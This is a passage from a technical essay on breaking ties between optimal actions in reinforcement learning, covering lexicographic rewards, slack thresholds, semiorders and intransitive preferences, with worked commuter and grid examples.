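The agreement breaks down once the agent can choose at random. Suppose a policy takes action 3 with probability 0.95 and action 2 otherwise. Its expected rewards are 0.95 on the first criterion and 1 on the second. In the lexicographic order it comes below action 1, because 0.95 is less than 1, but its weighted total is 0.955, above action 1's 0.9. Increasing the first weight corrects this comparison, but then a policy that takes action 3 even more often causes the same problem. If the first weight is 1, the second criterion disappears and actions 1 and 3 tie. (Rodriguez-Soto uses mixtures of actions 1 and 2 to make the point. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 in fact rank those correctly, but the conclusion is still right.)

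Finding the best policy is easier. With weights of 10 and 1, the totals are 10, 1 and 11, so action 3 is still the best and no mixture can beat it. Rodriguez-Soto proves that every finite problem has a utility function with the same best policies as the person's preference, as long as the preference is complete and transitive and each state has a best policy. But the proof gives positive values to the best results and zero to everything else, so constructing the function this way requires already knowing the best results.

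*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) makes the same distinction for ordinary reward functions. Any policy that assigns a single action to each state is optimal under some reward function. But a single reward function can reproduce a lexicographic ranking of *all* policies only in degenerate cases. With two criteria, these are the cases where one criterion has the same value for every policy, or where the two criteria rank all policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders.

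Whether this limitation matters depends on the use. A person who wants to describe the best way across a small grid can add a small bonus and ignore the limitation. Skalse and Abate care about the full ranking because learning algorithms often can't find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies they might produce.

### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory explains why these small weights eventually fail. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person who ranks lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. They proved that the ranking satisfies four axioms exactly when we can assign each outcome a single number, its utility, so that the person prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

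Completeness means that the person can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity that the comparisons form a consistent order. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the person prefers. The continuity axiom concerns three lotteries p, q and r. If p ≽ q ≽ r, then there is a probability α between 0 and 1 such that

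αp + (1 − α)r ∼ q

In words, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

The additive commuter satisfies this axiom. Let p be a quiet 20-minute trip, q a loud 20-minute trip and r a quiet 24-minute trip. Since quiet is worth 3, their values are −17, −20 and −21. A lottery with a 1/4 chance of p and a 3/4 chance of r has an expected value of −20, the same as q.

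Suppose the lexicographic commuter compares expected times first and considers the chance of quiet only if those are equal. Let r be a quiet 21-minute trip, with p and q as before. This commuter prefers p to q and q to r. If a mixture of p and r includes any chance of r, however small, its expected time is more than 20 minutes, so the commuter prefers q. If there is no chance of r, the mixture is just p, which the commuter prefers to q. No mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q, so continuity fails.

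A strict tie-breaker can still satisfy the other three axioms: completeness, transitivity and independence. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states a theorem, published by Hausner in 1954, that a ranking satisfies these three axioms if and only if a list of utilities can represent it, with expected utilities compared in lexicographic order. If continuity also holds, the list needs only one utility. A strict tie-breaker is therefore a coherent way to choose, even though no single utility can represent it across all lotteries.

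Hausner's theorem does not cover the commuter who uses a threshold. Thresholds can lead to cyclic preferences, as Fishburn (1976) noted, and these violate the transitivity that the theorem requires. The version of the tie-breaker claim that allows near ties therefore needs a different mathematical theory from the well-developed one that supports the strict version.

The theorem also doesn't specify how many numbers the list should contain. Shakerinava and colleagues found a simple condition under which two are enough and one is not. They suppose that there is an outcome o† so bad that any chance of it outweighs every difference among the safe outcomes. Formally, for all lotteries p and q over safe outcomes and every probability ε > 0,

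εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q

They call this "Safety First". They also assume that continuity holds among the safe lotteries, that the other three axioms hold throughout, and that the person prefers some safe outcomes to others. They prove that a two-part utility then represents the ranking. A safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome has utility (−1, 0). The person first minimises the probability of the unsafe outcome and compares ordinary utilities only when those probabilities are equal. In their planning example, the agent gives up a high reward when the route to it is riskier but pursues it when both directions are equally safe.

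In that example, safety comes first and the ordinary reward breaks ties. The tie-breaker account has the same mathematical structure, but it puts the task reward first and the person's preference second. The lexicographic commuter satisfies Safety First if the only possible outcomes are the two 20-minute trips and one 21-minute trip, because the extra minute is infinitely bad compared with any difference in noise.

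Someone might understandably refuse to accept a risk of catastrophe for a little more reward, but a commuter who likes quiet would probably walk one more second for a quieter route. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that objectives that cannot be traded off may be less common in practice, and that a single reward may suffice when the environment is fixed and known. People would probably give up a little reward to satisfy most of the preferences that break exact ties, but they don't have to when the options are exactly tied.

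## How does breaking one tie affect the choices that follow?

When two actions are exactly tied, taking either one loses no value as long as the agent acts optimally afterwards, a condition included in the definition of an action value. But an agent with a preference will use it to break later ties too. It isn't obvious that a series of tie-breaks loses no value just because each one would lose none on its own.

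### Why ties are harmless under discounting

In a problem with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, an agent can break every tie between best actions however it likes without lowering its expected return. Suppose it does this for n steps and then follows an optimal policy. The last of the n choices does not lower the expected return, because optimal behaviour follows it. The same is then true of the choice before it, and so on back to the first, so the agent's expected return is the best possible.

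Now suppose the agent never stops breaking ties in its own way. Its expected rewards are the same for the first n steps and can differ only after that. If every reward is between −M and M, the difference in return is at most

2M · γⁿ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and M = 1, this is about 0.0005 after 100 steps. Since n can be as large as we like, there is no difference.

The argument holds however the agent breaks ties, whether by coin toss, alphabetical order or mood. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses this freedom in an algorithm for problems with uncertain transition probabilities. While computing the optimal values, the algorithm breaks ties by the order in which the input lists the actions. Afterwards, it allows any probability distribution over the best actions.

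The walk across the grid has no discounting, but every route ends after four moves, so the backward argument alone covers it.

### The waiting exception

The way an agent breaks ties can reduce its total reward in a problem with no discounting and no guaranteed end. Suppose that at each step an agent can wait, for a reward of 0, or finish, for a reward of 1. Both actions are worth 1 at every step, because an agent that waits can still finish at the next step. But an agent that always breaks the tie towards waiting never finishes and earns 0.

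No single choice to wait is a mistake, because a return of 1 is still available even after a thousand waits. The action value of waiting is calculated on the assumption that the agent will eventually finish, but an agent that always waits never does. The earlier proof fails here because the reward always lies beyond step n and is not discounted. An agent that breaks each tie with a coin toss will finish with probability 1, so its expected return is 1.

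A discount factor of 0.99 would remove the tie by reducing the value of waiting to 0.99. A penalty of 0.01 for each wait would do the same.

*Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (2016) shows how this tie can disrupt policy iteration, a standard algorithm that calculates the value of its current policy and then switches to the actions that look best by those values. If the current policy is to finish, both actions look equally good, so the algorithm may switch to waiting. Waiting forever is worth 0, so finishing then looks better and the algorithm switches back, and it can keep alternating between the two.

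Always favouring the action that ends the task can fail. If finishing gives a reward of −1 instead of 1, it is best to wait forever. But an algorithm that starts with the policy of finishing calculates a value of −1 for both actions, and if it breaks the tie in favour of finishing, it never switches to waiting.

Researchers often exclude such cases by assumption. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) considers problems in which an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. It assumes that any policy that might never reach the goal has an infinite cost from at least one starting state, which is guaranteed if every step has a positive cost.

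If an agent enjoys waiting, no fixed number of waits is best, because waiting once more before finishing earns the same task reward and is more enjoyable. Randomising can help. Suppose the agent finishes with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. The probability that it is still waiting after n steps is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero, so it finishes with probability 1, yet its expected number of waits is infinite. *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) proves that randomising gives no advantage in lexicographic problems if the payoffs have finite expected values under every strategy, but that the best strategy may require it otherwise.

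### Looking past the next block

Even when all ways of breaking ties earn the same task reward, some satisfy the person's preference better than others. Suppose a commuter who likes quiet can take either of two routes, each four blocks long. The mill route has one quiet block followed by three noisy ones, and the canal route has one noisy block followed by three quiet ones. If the commuter breaks the tie by comparing only the first block of each route, they take the mill route and get one quiet block instead of three.

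The preference therefore needs its own action value. If each quiet block counts as 1, the mill route is worth 1 and the canal route 3. A commuter who cares much more about the near future might still choose the mill route. If each block counts γ times as much as the one before it, the canal route is worth γ + γ² + γ³, which is less than the mill route's 1 when γ is below about 0.54.

Foresight also means predicting one's own later choices. *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework* (Etchart-Vincent, 2002) describes a person who can stay sober but cannot stop drinking once they start. They would most like to drink for a while and then stop. A "myopic" person starts drinking with this plan and becomes an addict, while a "sophisticated" person foresees that they would not stop and refuses the first glass. In the waiting problem, an agent that knows it will always break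 later ties towards waiting should likewise finish now.

### Preferences about whole routes

Quiet can be added up block by block, but some preferences depend on the whole route. Of the six routes across the grid, two have one turn, two have two and two have three. A walker who dislikes turning and has reached the centre cell should continue right if they came from the left, but down if they came from above. A rule based only on the current cell cannot give the right answer in both cases.

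Rewards that depend only on the cell and the move have the same limitation. For a walker who arrives from the left, going right from the centre and then down must earn more than going down and then right. For a walker who arrives from above, it must earn less. The remaining cells and moves are the same in both cases, so no set of rewards can satisfy both requirements. (A small bonus on the top right and bottom left corners does make the two single-turn routes the best. But it doesn't tell a walker who ends up in the centre by accident what to do there.)

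Including the last move in the state solves this problem. The centre then becomes two states, one for each direction of arrival, and the nine cells become 13 states. An ordinary penalty for each turn now expresses the preference.

Shakerinava and colleagues state the underlying requirement as an axiom called Memorylessness. Roughly, past events do not change how the agent ranks possible futures, unless an event makes all futures equally good. If the events are just moves, the walker violates this axiom. Right-then-down and down-then-right each contain one turn, so they tie when considered alone, but after a move to the right, right-then-down is better. If each event also includes whether the walker turned, the walker no longer violates the axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that a list of step-by-step rewards, with totals compared lexicographically, can represent exactly those rankings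 that satisfy Memorylessness, completeness, transitivity and independence.

Direct comparisons between options raise the same issue. In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) note that several earlier models compare whole histories and do not guarantee that a policy without memory does as well as one with it. Their model compares state-action pairs instead. They prove that, under a standard condition on the transitions, some policy that uses only the current state is optimal even among policies that use the full history, though it may have to randomise. This would help the walker only if the state already included the last move.

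Other preferences require remembering different information. A commuter who minds only the loudest street on the way has to remember how loud the loudest one so far was. After an 80-decibel street, it doesn't matter whether the next is at 60 or 75 decibels, but after a 50-decibel one it does. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) handles such cases by adding the largest cost so far and a memory of relevant past events to the state.

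### Lexicographic value iteration

Once the states contain enough information, a planner can give the task reward strict priority by solving the problem in stages. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) introduced one such algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*. Their version allows slack, but the one below permits no loss of task reward.

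The planner first calculates the action values Q₁ for the task reward. In each state s, it keeps only the actions with the highest Q₁ and discards the rest. Call the remaining set A₁(s). It then calculates action values for the second criterion, whose reward is R₂:

Q₂(s, a) = R₂(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · max Q₂(s′, a′), with a′ restricted to A₁(s′)

Finally, it takes the action in A₁(s) with the highest Q₂. If several actions still tie, it can use a third criterion to choose among them in the same way.

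The restriction on *future* actions is easy to overlook. In the altered grid, entering the top right corner gives a task reward of −2 and every other move gives −1. Suppose the walker also likes shade, and gets 5 units of it on entering the top right corner, 2 on entering the bottom left corner, 1 on entering the centre and none on entering any other cell. Shade is not discounted.

| Cell | Actions kept for the task reward | Total shade after moving right | Total shade after moving down |
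|---|---|---|---|
| Start | right, down | 1 | 2 |
| Top middle | down | discarded | 1 |
| Left middle | right, down | 1 | 2 |
| Centre | right, down | 0 | 0 |

The walker should go down twice and then right twice, for 2 units of shade. A planner that calculated shade without the restriction would get 5 units for moving right at the start, so it would break the first tie that way. It could not then enter the shady corner without losing task reward, and would end up with 1 unit.

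Under discounting, any way of choosing among the tied actions is optimal, so this procedure considers exactly the policies that are optimal for the task from every state. In the waiting problem, however, it can fail. The task reward leaves both actions available, so if the second criterion gives a discounted reward for each wait, the planner waits forever and earns the lowest possible task return, even though the task was supposed to have absolute priority.

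### Learning the ties

Lexicographic value iteration requires known transition probabilities and rewards. An agent that learns by trial and error has only estimates, and estimates of equal values are rarely exactly equal. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat actions as tied if their estimated values differ by no more than a tolerance τ. Their agent keeps a separate estimate of Q for each reward. When it updates the estimate for a lower-priority reward, it considers only future actions that are among the best for all higher-priority rewards.

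They prove that this agent converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under certain conditions. The states and actions must be finite and the rewards bounded. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, with learning rates that shrink at a suitable speed. Either every discount factor must be below 1 or every policy must eventually end the task, which excludes the waiting problem. τ must be positive but smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions in the same state.

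This last condition cannot be quite right as printed. If two actions are exactly tied, the smallest difference is zero and no positive τ is below it, so the theorem would exclude the cases where a tie-breaker matters. Presumably the minimum should cover only actions whose values differ. Even then, Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that one generally can't know the right size of τ in advance.

They also describe methods that adjust the policy directly, improving lower-priority rewards while penalising losses on higher-priority ones. These methods reach a local or global lexicographic optimum under the same conditions that let the single-reward algorithm they build on reach an ordinary optimum.

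In the experiments, safety was the first priority and performance the second. One task was a large grid with unsafe squares, where random moves sometimes pushed the agent off course. A neural-network version of the value-based method was the safest of the algorithms tested there but earned no reward. The two policy-based methods were about as safe as most of the competitors and earned the most reward. The convergence theorem for the value-based method covers only agents that store a separate value for every state and action, so it did not apply to the neural network.

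Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that such a small τ limits the value-based method to strict lexicographic order. They study goals with a threshold, such as arriving within 30 minutes, beyond which improvement doesn't matter. The Bellman equation does not hold for these goals. Whether a detour is acceptable depends on how much time the traveller has already used, so the current location is again not enough to decide.

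### Seidenfeld's argument

So far the agents have compared risky options by expected return. The proof that ties are harmless relies on this method of comparison, which lets us replace one continuation with another of equal value without changing the value of earlier choices. Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, used this kind of replacement to argue against theories that drop independence, the expected utility axiom about mixing two lotteries with the same third one.

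For example, a cautious agent might value a gamble between two sums of money at the lower sum plus the extra money times the square of its probability. This agent would value an even chance of $20 or nothing at 0.25 × 20 = $5, so the gamble ties with a certain $5.

Now someone offers the agent a game. A fair coin is tossed, and heads pays $20. After tails, the agent chooses between a certain $5 and a second toss for $20 or nothing. At that point the two options tie. Before the first toss, however, the agent values the plans differently:

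| Plan if the coin lands tails | Possible results | Value before the first toss |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $5 | 50% $20, 50% $5 | 5 + 0.25 × 15 = $8.75 |
| Toss again | 75% $20, 25% nothing | 0.5625 × 20 = $11.25 |

If the agent is offered a guaranteed $10 instead of playing, it should play only if it would toss again after tails. Its first decision therefore depends on how it would break a later tie, even though it will be indifferent between the options at that point.

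Seidenfeld holds that an acceptable plan should stay acceptable when we swap an option at a later choice point for one the agent regards as equal at that point. The cautious agent violates this principle. Foresight alone doesn't help, because the agent has to predict which of two tied options it will take, and it has no basis for a prediction when it is indifferent between them.

Edward McClennen, who favoured giving up independence, objected that the principle assumes what Seidenfeld wanted to prove. Seidenfeld then tried to derive the principle from backward induction, the method of working out later choices first. Rabinowicz's *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents* (2000) continues a dispute over whether that derivation is valid. In *Substitution of indifferent options at choice nodes and admissibility* (2000), Seidenfeld replied that it applies only to agents whose preferences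 stay stable, and that an agent like the one above must change its ranking of the two options at some choice points. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) finds Seidenfeld's argument more persuasive than its critics had allowed, and argues that the central issue is how we model future choices between tied options.

One natural reply is to let the original plan break the tie. After tails, the agent remembers that it had planned to toss again and does so, which is no worse by its current values. But *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) shows how to turn such a tie into a conflict by making one option slightly worse. Making the other slightly better has the same effect. If the certain $5 becomes $5.50, the agent strictly prefers it after tails. Before the first toss, though, the plan to take it is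 worth only about $9.13, so the agent still prefers the plan to toss again, and no tie-breaking rule can satisfy both preferences.

The agent can still avoid this conflict in two ways. It can be "resolute" and stick to its plan, even though it would choose differently if it considered only what lies ahead. Or it can evaluate the two tosses separately instead of combining them into one set of probabilities. If it first replaces each option after tails with its value of $5, both plans are worth $8.75 and the conflict disappears. But it then values a 75% chance of $20 at $11.25 when one draw decides it and at $8.75 when the same chance is split into two stages. Etchart-Vincent discusses both methods and concludes that violating independence need not make a person inconsistent over time.

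Seidenfeld's argument is mainly a problem for theories that keep a complete, transitive ranking but drop independence, such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory. According to the journal's *Editors' Note* on the debate, Seidenfeld argued that Isaac Levi's theory, which drops the complete ranking rather than independence, avoids this kind of incoherence. In the broader debate, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that people who favour or avoid bets with unknown odds will, in some sequences of choices, give up something they could simply have kept and get nothing in return.

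A strict tie-breaker who compares expected task reward first and expected quiet second satisfies independence, so the argument doesn't apply to them. It can apply to a commuter with slack, such as one who ignores differences of up to 3 minutes in expected time. Suppose this commuter can walk either a loud 20-minute route or a quiet 24-minute one, and there is an even chance that a colleague will drive them instead, which takes 20 minutes. Beforehand, the plans differ by only 2 minutes in expected time, so the commuter plans to take the quiet route. If the colleague doesn't come, the difference is 4 minutes, so they take the loud route instead.

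## How large a loss can still be treated as a tie?

The commuter example assumes that differences of up to 3 minutes can be ignored. A robot that learns from people needs an actual number for this limit, because it has to decide whether a person's detour is a preference to copy or a failure at the task. Tripathi calculates the limit, δ, from the task alone, without considering what the person notices or cares about.

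### A threshold taken from the optimal policy

When chance affects the outcome, an optimal policy does worse on some runs than on others. Tripathi runs the optimal policy many times and sets the acceptable range from the best return down to the value that 95% of the returns reach or exceed. The thesis describes this lower end as the worst-case performance of the best policy, although 5% of the runs do worse. Expressed as a shortfall, δ is the optimal policy's average return minus the lower end of the range.

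The next step is to estimate R̂ from a person's demonstrations, train a policy on it and run that policy many times as well. If all its returns fall inside the range, the person's preference is compatible with the task. If all of them fall outside, the robot should not adopt the preference. If only some fall inside, the robot learns only from those runs.

Tripathi tried this on two tasks. One is a game on a 5×5 grid, where chance affects the result of each move. The game ends on reaching the goal, which gives +20, or hitting a bomb, which gives −3. A cell between walls gives +1, each cell in the top row is lava and gives −1, and every step carries a penalty. The other is a simulated three-lane highway with random noise in the vehicles' speed and steering. The person drives one car from the keyboard among others that behave randomly. The reward favours a suitable speed, a safe distance and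 few lane changes, with +10 for completing 30 time steps without a collision.

| Task | What the person's policy does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Reaches the goal but misses the +1 | Acceptable |
| Grid | Hits the bomb | Unacceptable |
| Grid | Takes a longer path, sometimes collecting both rewards and reaching the goal | Partly acceptable |
| Highway | Speeds, follows too closely, overtakes often and crashes | Unacceptable |
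| Highway | Sometimes speeds, changes lanes or follows too closely, but does not crash | Partly acceptable |

Almost any minimum return would rule out the player who hits the bomb and the driver who crashes, so these cases help little in setting the threshold. The partly acceptable cases are more informative, but the thesis gives no rule for how much overlap is enough.

The thesis presents its results mainly as plots and reports no participant study, so the experiments provide no evidence that anyone regarded these losses as a tie. Tripathi describes the player who misses the +1 as "only able" to get the +20, which sounds more like a lack of skill than a preference.

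Keeping only the runs with good returns is also risky, because a run's return depends on luck as well as on the robot's choices. Suppose a path next to the bomb ends in an explosion one time in ten. The other nine runs may all have acceptable returns, so if the robot discards the explosions, the path always works in the runs it keeps. This does not seem to have happened in the grid, where a heat map shows the final policy avoiding the path around the bomb.

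### Luck is not indifference

The main problem with δ is that it measures how much luck there is in the environment. Suppose the optimal policy's returns follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20, and a person's choice leads to a return of 16.

| Standard deviation of the optimal returns | Lower end of the range | δ | Verdict on a return of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 | 1.6 | Outside |
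| 5 | 11.8 | 8.2 | Inside |

The person gives up the same 4 units in both cases, and may be equally aware of the loss and equally willing to accept it. Only the noise has changed. If the person's policy has a mean of 16 and the same spread as the optimal one, about 1% of its runs fall inside the range in the quieter environment and about 80% in the noisier one. (Whether 80% would be enough is one of the things the thesis leaves open.)

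Without randomness, every optimal run has the same return, so the range shrinks to a single point and only exact ties pass. The commuter's one-minute detour fails on an empty road, but if traffic makes the trip through shop A vary around 20 minutes with a standard deviation of 5, even an eight-minute detour passes. The choice of $1,000,000 over $1,000,001, which Tripathi and colleagues used to motivate near ties, also fails because it involves no chance.

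Accepting a 5% risk of a bad result is different from accepting that result every time, which weakens one possible defence of the threshold as a safety rule. The defence is that anyone who lets a robot follow the optimal policy has to accept that it will sometimes do badly, so perhaps they should also accept a person's policy that does no worse than that. But the loss from a consistently worse policy doesn't average out over many runs, as bad luck does. If optimal runs have a mean return of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, a single return of 16 is unremarkable. The average of 100 optimal runs has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so an average of 16 would be eight standard deviations below the mean.

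The threshold may not be unique. Suppose two optimal policies have the same expected return of −4, but one always returns −4 and the other returns −3 or −5 with equal probability. A return of −5 is within the second policy's range but not the first's, so whether it counts as a preference depends on how the learning algorithm happened to break the tie between them.

Tripathi calls the threshold a "very strict bound" and hopes to relax it in future work, for example by setting separate thresholds for particular features of the task. The threshold is strict in predictable environments but can be very loose in unpredictable ones. To find out what loss a person considers negligible, one would have to vary the loss and observe or ask the person, as the added-cost test does.

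### How small losses add up

Research on planning introduces slack differently, by loosening a strict order of priorities. A strict order is too rigid for many choices. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, ask who would let a difference of a few dollars stop them from buying a house in a much more desirable neighbourhood.

Lexicographic value iteration, in the version by Wray and colleagues, lets a planner give up a limited amount on the first objective to do better on the second. Their example is a car that can drive itself on main roads but not on small streets. When the driver is attentive, travel time comes first, but the planner has 10 seconds of slack in the expected time, which it can use to choose roads where the car can drive itself. When the driver is tired, reducing fatigue comes first. On a map of the streets north of Boston Common, the resulting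 policy takes a direct route for an attentive driver and a longer, self-driven one for a tired driver.

The difficulty is that a planner makes many choices, and each could use the slack again. Let δ now be the total loss that the planner may accept, and η the loss it may accept in a single choice. In each state s, it keeps every action a for which

max Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η

where Q₁ is the action value for the first objective. Setting η equal to δ would be far too generous. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a total of δ = 10, an agent that lost 10 at every step would lose 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100.

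To find the right allowance, let L be the largest total loss possible from any state. The present choice loses at most η. The later choices lose at most L, measured from the next state, and the discount reduces this to γL. So

L ≤ η + γL, which gives L ≤ η / (1 − γ)

The total loss stays within δ if the allowance per step is η = (1 − γ)δ. With δ = 10, the allowance is 1 when γ = 0.9 and 0.1 when γ = 0.99. It approaches 0 as γ approaches 1.

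This guarantee covers the worst case, in which the agent uses its whole allowance at every step. Wray and colleagues say it can be relaxed in practice. Tercan and Prabhu complain that slacks small enough for the guarantee are generally "too tight to allow user preferences". They cite Pineda and colleagues, who found larger slacks useful in practice even though the guarantee no longer applies.

The altered grid, where entering the top right corner carries an extra penalty of 1, shows why the allowance is so tight. Suppose a designer accepts a total loss of 1, which is exactly what the walker loses by going through the corner for the view. There is no discounting and every route has four moves, so splitting the limit equally allows a loss of 0.25 per move. The walker loses the full 1 on the move from the top middle cell to the corner, so a planner that checks each move forbids the route even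 though its total loss is within the limit.

### One budget for the whole trip

In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (2022), Miura, Wray and Zilberstein propose an algorithm for stochastic shortest path problems (SSPs) which limits only the total loss. They point out that per-step allowances rule out too many actions and can produce policies arbitrarily worse than the best one. Their algorithm first finds the lowest expected first cost from the starting state, then minimises the second cost among all policies whose expected first cost is at most δ higher.

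The best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose there are two routes to the goal. One has 1 unit of noise, and the other has none but takes 1 minute longer. If δ is 0.3 minutes, a traveller who always takes the same route must take the noisy one. But a traveller who takes the quiet route with probability 0.3 loses 0.3 minutes on average, which is just within the limit, and reduces the expected noise to 0.7.

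This is a sensible way to use a budget, but it is hard to describe as breaking a perceived tie. Someone who considers a minute negligible has no reason to take the noisy route on seven days out of ten, while someone who minds losing a minute knowingly accepts that loss on the other three days, even though it is more than three times δ. A budget limits how much a person or designer is willing to lose, and they may notice and regret all of that loss.

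Allowing slack can be sensible even when nobody regards the options as equivalent. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein use a lexicographic order with slack to reduce the harmful side effects of agents whose models leave out part of the world. The agent learns a penalty for side effects from feedback, and slack lets it accept a somewhat worse result on its main task to avoid them. The approach reduced side effects in all three domains they tried.

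Someone still has to decide how large the budget should be. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives an agent three actions, with one value for obeying norms and another for ordinary reward:

| Action | Value for obeying norms | Value for reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Under a strict order that puts norms first, the agent takes a. With a tolerance of 0.5, a and c remain, and the agent takes c for its higher reward. With a tolerance of 1 or more, it takes b. The paper leaves the choice of tolerance to an expert, and reasonable experts could disagree about whether 5 more units of reward are worth the extra risk of breaking a norm.

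### Can a weighted sum replace slack?

When objectives are strictly ordered and the problem is finite, a weighted sum with a small enough weight on the second objective gives the same best choice as the strict order. Wray and colleagues prove that weighted sums can miss the best policy in their more general model. In their example, an agent can stay or leave in each of four states, and their algorithm finds the policy of staying in all four. A weighted sum can lead the agent to stay in both states of one pair only if the weights are exactly 1/3 and 2/3 and ties go to staying. The other pair requires weights of 2/3 and 1/3, so no single choice of weights works for all four states.

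The proof sets all slack to zero and uses an order of priorities that changes from state to state. It therefore shows that a changing order can defeat weighted sums, but not that slack can. A simple choice between three routes shows that slack can as well:

| Route | Minutes | Quiet blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 0 |
| Market | 13 | 1 |
| River | 14 | 10 |

With a slack of 3 minutes, the direct and market routes remain, and the market route wins because it has a quiet block. If each quiet block is instead treated as worth w minutes, the direct route beats the market route when w is less than 3, and the river route beats it when w is more than 1/9. Every value of w meets at least one of these conditions, so no value makes the market route the best choice.

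This shows that slack is a different rule from an ordinary trade-off, but it doesn't make slack look very reasonable. The commuter walks 3 extra minutes for one quiet block, then refuses to walk 1 more minute for nine more. An abrupt limit might make sense for someone catching a train that leaves at a fixed time, but it seems an odd way to describe somebody's taste for quiet. Many people willing to take the market route would presumably take the river route instead.

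### Differences too small to notice

Neither a budget nor the spread of optimal returns accounts for what the person can tell apart, but mathematical psychology has a model that does. Standard theory assumes that indifference is transitive, so if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, note that the usual assumptions imply that people can tell options apart almost perfectly.

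Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped the assumption that indifference is transitive. In his example, someone prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. They are given 401 cups, the first with one cube and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. They can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between them, yet they prefer the first cup to the last.

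A semiorder is a ranking with such a threshold. In the usual numerical form, x is better than y exactly when

f(x) > f(y) + σ

where f gives each option a value and σ is the smallest difference that has to be exceeded. For a commuter with 3 minutes of slack, f is the travel time with a minus sign and σ is 3. A 10-minute route ties with a 12-minute one, and the 12-minute route ties with a 14-minute one, but the 10-minute route is better than the 14-minute one.

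R_Human, the person's interpretation of the task reward in the poster by Tripathi and colleagues, cannot represent the commuter's perceived ties accurately. To include them, it must give the 10- and 12-minute routes the same return, and likewise the 12- and 14-minute routes. The 10- and 14-minute routes then also have the same return, although the commuter distinguishes between them. No reward function can represent all the ties of a person with a threshold without adding false ones, so an observer would also need a value for σ.

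### From thresholds to cycles

A semiorder on its own produces no cycles of strict preference. If x exceeds y by more than σ and y exceeds z by more than σ, then x exceeds z by more than 2σ. Cycles can arise when a second criterion breaks the ties. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) calls this combination a lexicographic semiorder. For example, an employer who knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable might treat two candidates within 3 points of each other as equally bright and hire the more experienced one.

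The looser version of the tie-breaker claim has the same structure. Suppose the commuter can walk for 10, 12 or 14 minutes, and each longer route is quieter.

| Pair of routes | Difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or 12 minutes | 2 minutes, ignored | 12, for the quiet |
| 12 or 14 minutes | 2 minutes, ignored | 14, for the quiet |
| 10 or 14 minutes | 4 minutes, decisive | 10, for the time |

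The commuter chooses 12 over 10, 14 over 12 and 10 over 14, which is a cycle. Giving each route a single value cannot reproduce these choices, because each route would need a higher value than itself.

Tversky designed two experiments to see whether people would choose in cycles. One used five gambles, whose prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Cards stated the prizes in dollars but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to judge. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, the 8 who seemed likely to choose in cycles each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles over five weeks.

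Six of the eight produced cycles in their majority choices, and a statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them. One student took the larger prize at least 75% of the time in every pair of neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. The second experiment, in which students selected college applicants, also produced more cycles than transitive preferences would predict. The participants did not realise that their choices were intransitive, and some emphatically denied it.

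These results show that the pattern can occur, but they don't show how common it is, because Tversky selected the participants and spaced the options to produce it. Whether they show even that much is disputed. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered the data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking. One difficulty is that people's tastes may vary from trial to trial. Suppose someone ranks three options in the order A, B, C on a third of the trials, B, C, A on another third and C, A, B on the rest. They choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, although their ranking is transitive on every trial.

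### Exploiting the cycle

Suppose each route requires a permit and the commuter has one for the 14-minute route. A trader offers to swap it for a permit for the 10-minute route if the commuter adds one cent, and the commuter accepts because the route is shorter. The trader then offers the 12-minute route for another cent. The commuter accepts because that route is quieter and they treat a 2-minute difference as a tie. For the same reason, they pay a third cent to swap the 12-minute route for the 14-minute one. They now have their original permit and three cents less, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

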